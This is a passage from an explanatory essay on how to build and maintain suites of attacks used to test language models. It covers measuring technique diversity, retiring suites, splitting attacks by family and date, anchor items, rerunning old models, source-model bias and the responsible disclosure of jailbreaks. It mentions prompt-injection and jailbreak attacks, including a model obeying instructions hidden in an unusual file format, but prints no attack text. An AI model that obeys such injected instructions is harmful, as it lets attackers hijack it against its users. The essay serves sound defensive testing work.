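Here pᵢ is the share of attacks that use technique i, and m is the number of techniques. If ten techniques each account for a tenth of the batch, the result is 10. If an automated attacker instead generates 1,000 attacks, of which 910 use one technique and the other 90 are split evenly among nine others, the result is 1.2, so the batch is hardly more varied than if it used a single technique. The tester could then limit the number of attacks per technique or have the attacker generate more that use the rare ones.

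This measure is reliable only if the labels are accurate. A language model may give one technique several names, which makes a batch look more varied than it is. It may also label a new technique as a familiar one, which hides the attacks that the tester most wants to find.

### A maintenance routine

A tester can set the conditions for retiring a version before anyone has results to defend. The most obvious condition is that the leading models have too few failures to compare, which is why Anthropic dropped ART. If 5 of 1,000 independent attacks succeed against one model and 10 against another, chance could easily explain the difference, but it could not plausibly explain a difference between 50 and 100. A tester might therefore start preparing a replacement when fewer than about ten attacks succeed against each of the best models.

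Other good reasons to retire a suite are that its items have leaked, its scenarios no longer resemble real products, or models rank very differently under new attacks than under the suite. The last can happen while the suite's scores are still well above zero. The retired version remains useful for finding regressions.

**Splitting by family and date.** Developers want new attacks for training as well as testing. Dividing a batch by both technique and date gives a much clearer result than dividing it at random:

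| | Appeared before the cutoff date | Appeared after the cutoff date |
|---|---|---|
| **Family used in training** | Use for training | Tests resistance to new examples of a known technique |
| **Family withheld from training** | Tests a new technique, unless the model's original data included it | Tests a technique the model is unlikely to have seen |

The cutoff between training and test attacks should be no earlier than the date the developer stopped collecting training data of any kind. The tester should also remove test attacks that closely resemble training attacks, whatever their dates. Contestants have recognizable habits, so it also makes sense to keep all of each contestant's attacks in either the training set or the test set. An outside firm can run the test without showing the developer any of the scenarios, as Trajectory Labs did for Claude Code.

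Some attacks should stay exactly the same from one version of a suite to the next. Exam boards reuse questions in this way to compare papers from different years, and call them anchor items. In an attack suite, anchor items are mainly useful for detecting changes in the test itself. Suppose 40 of 100 anchor attacks succeeded against an old downloadable model last year. If 41 succeed against the same model this year, the grader and software are probably behaving as before. If only 25 succeed, the tester should check whether either has changed before comparing any scores. Such a check could have flagged the change in Anthropic's coding test, where an updated evaluation moved the same model's refusal rate by almost six percentage points.

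Anchors, the attacks kept unchanged between versions of a collection, should include some that are easy, some moderately hard and some hard for the reference models to resist. If an attack never succeeds against those models, its success rate can only rise, so it can't be used to detect improvement. Anchors should also remain private. Even private anchors become less useful as developers train against similar attacks, so testers should add new ones at least one version before removing the old ones, and run both sets in that version.

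**Rerunning old models.** Anchors alone can't show how a new model would compare with an old one on new attacks. For that, the tester has to run the old model on the new version. In an invented example, each version has 500 attacks, and a developer's latest model scores 1% on version 1 and 12% on version 2. A reader who saw only those two numbers might think that the model had become much less robust. The tester then reruns its predecessor:

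| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 2% (10 attacks) | 30% (150 attacks) |
| Latest model | 1% (5 attacks) | 12% (60 attacks) |

Both models do worse on version 2, so its attacks are harder to resist. The latest model does better than its predecessor on both versions, but version 2 gives much stronger evidence of this. A difference between 10 and 5 successful attacks could easily be luck, but one between 150 and 60 is about seven times the standard error if the attacks are independent.

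The tester should check whether any of the new attacks were found by attacking the previous model. Suppose that 100 of the 500 were, and that 70 of those work on that model again. The other 400 succeed 80 times against the previous model (20%) and 48 times against the latest one (12%). The latest model is still better, but on these 400 attacks the success rate against it is 40% lower than against its predecessor, instead of the 60% measured on all 500.

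On the benchmark built from the late 2025 contest, 45% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. The attack set was biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro because 344 of its 2,679 attacks had already worked on that model in the contest. Even if all 344 worked again, at least about 37% of the other attacks must have succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with at most about 18% against Gemini 3 Pro. The bias therefore can't account for the whole improvement.

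The tester shouldn't use such a pair of results to convert one version's scores into the other's. In the invented example, the rate rose 15-fold for the previous model and 12-fold for the latest, and a third model might show no increase. It is safer to compare models within each version and link the comparisons through a model that ran on both. If the latest model's rate is 0.4 times the previous model's on version 2, and the next model's rate is half the latest model's on version 3, then the next model's rate is about 0.2 times the previous model's. This is only a rough summary of the trend, because the two versions contain different attacks.

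Testers need access to old models to compare results across versions of a suite. Developers eventually withdraw models from their services, sometimes before a new version of the suite is ready. A few downloadable models, saved with their exact settings, can serve as permanent reference points. For proprietary models, testers can run the new version on the old model before the developer withdraws it.

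### Biases in a refreshed collection

The bias against models that supplied the attacks can distort even a very low score. About 67 of the contest benchmark's attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5. Of the 44 attacks in the benchmark that were originally collected against that model, at least half worked again, so they account for about a third or more of its failures. Leaving out the attacks collected against each model removes this direct effect, but each model then takes a slightly different test.

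How hard a collection is also depends on which models its attacks were collected from. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A collection that takes most of its attacks from vulnerable models therefore hardly tests the most robust ones. Taking equal numbers from each model can correct this, but the collection may then be small because so few attacks beat the most robust models.

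Selecting attacks that work on several models, as the IPI benchmark does, reduces the bias against any one source model. It also removes attacks on weaknesses that only one model has. Suppose that only one model obeys any instruction in a certain unusual file format. A rule that admits only attacks that beat three models would exclude every attack that uses the format, so the model could score very well while remaining easy to hijack. Testers can keep a separate group of attacks for each model and report those results alongside results from the common set.

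Publishing new attacks helps attackers as well as testers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make known jailbreaks easier to reproduce and run at scale. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which had beaten a Qwen model but had failed on every proprietary model in their tests. This limits the harm, but testers can learn little from the public sample about the attacks that matter most.

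Testers can also give developers advance notice of attacks. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the research organization Transluce warns developers before publishing the most serious flaws, including universal jailbreaks, if a warning is reasonably likely to reduce harm. A developer that gets a warning can fix the general weakness or just block the examples. To find out which it did, testers need to withhold some attacks of the same kind and run them after the fix.
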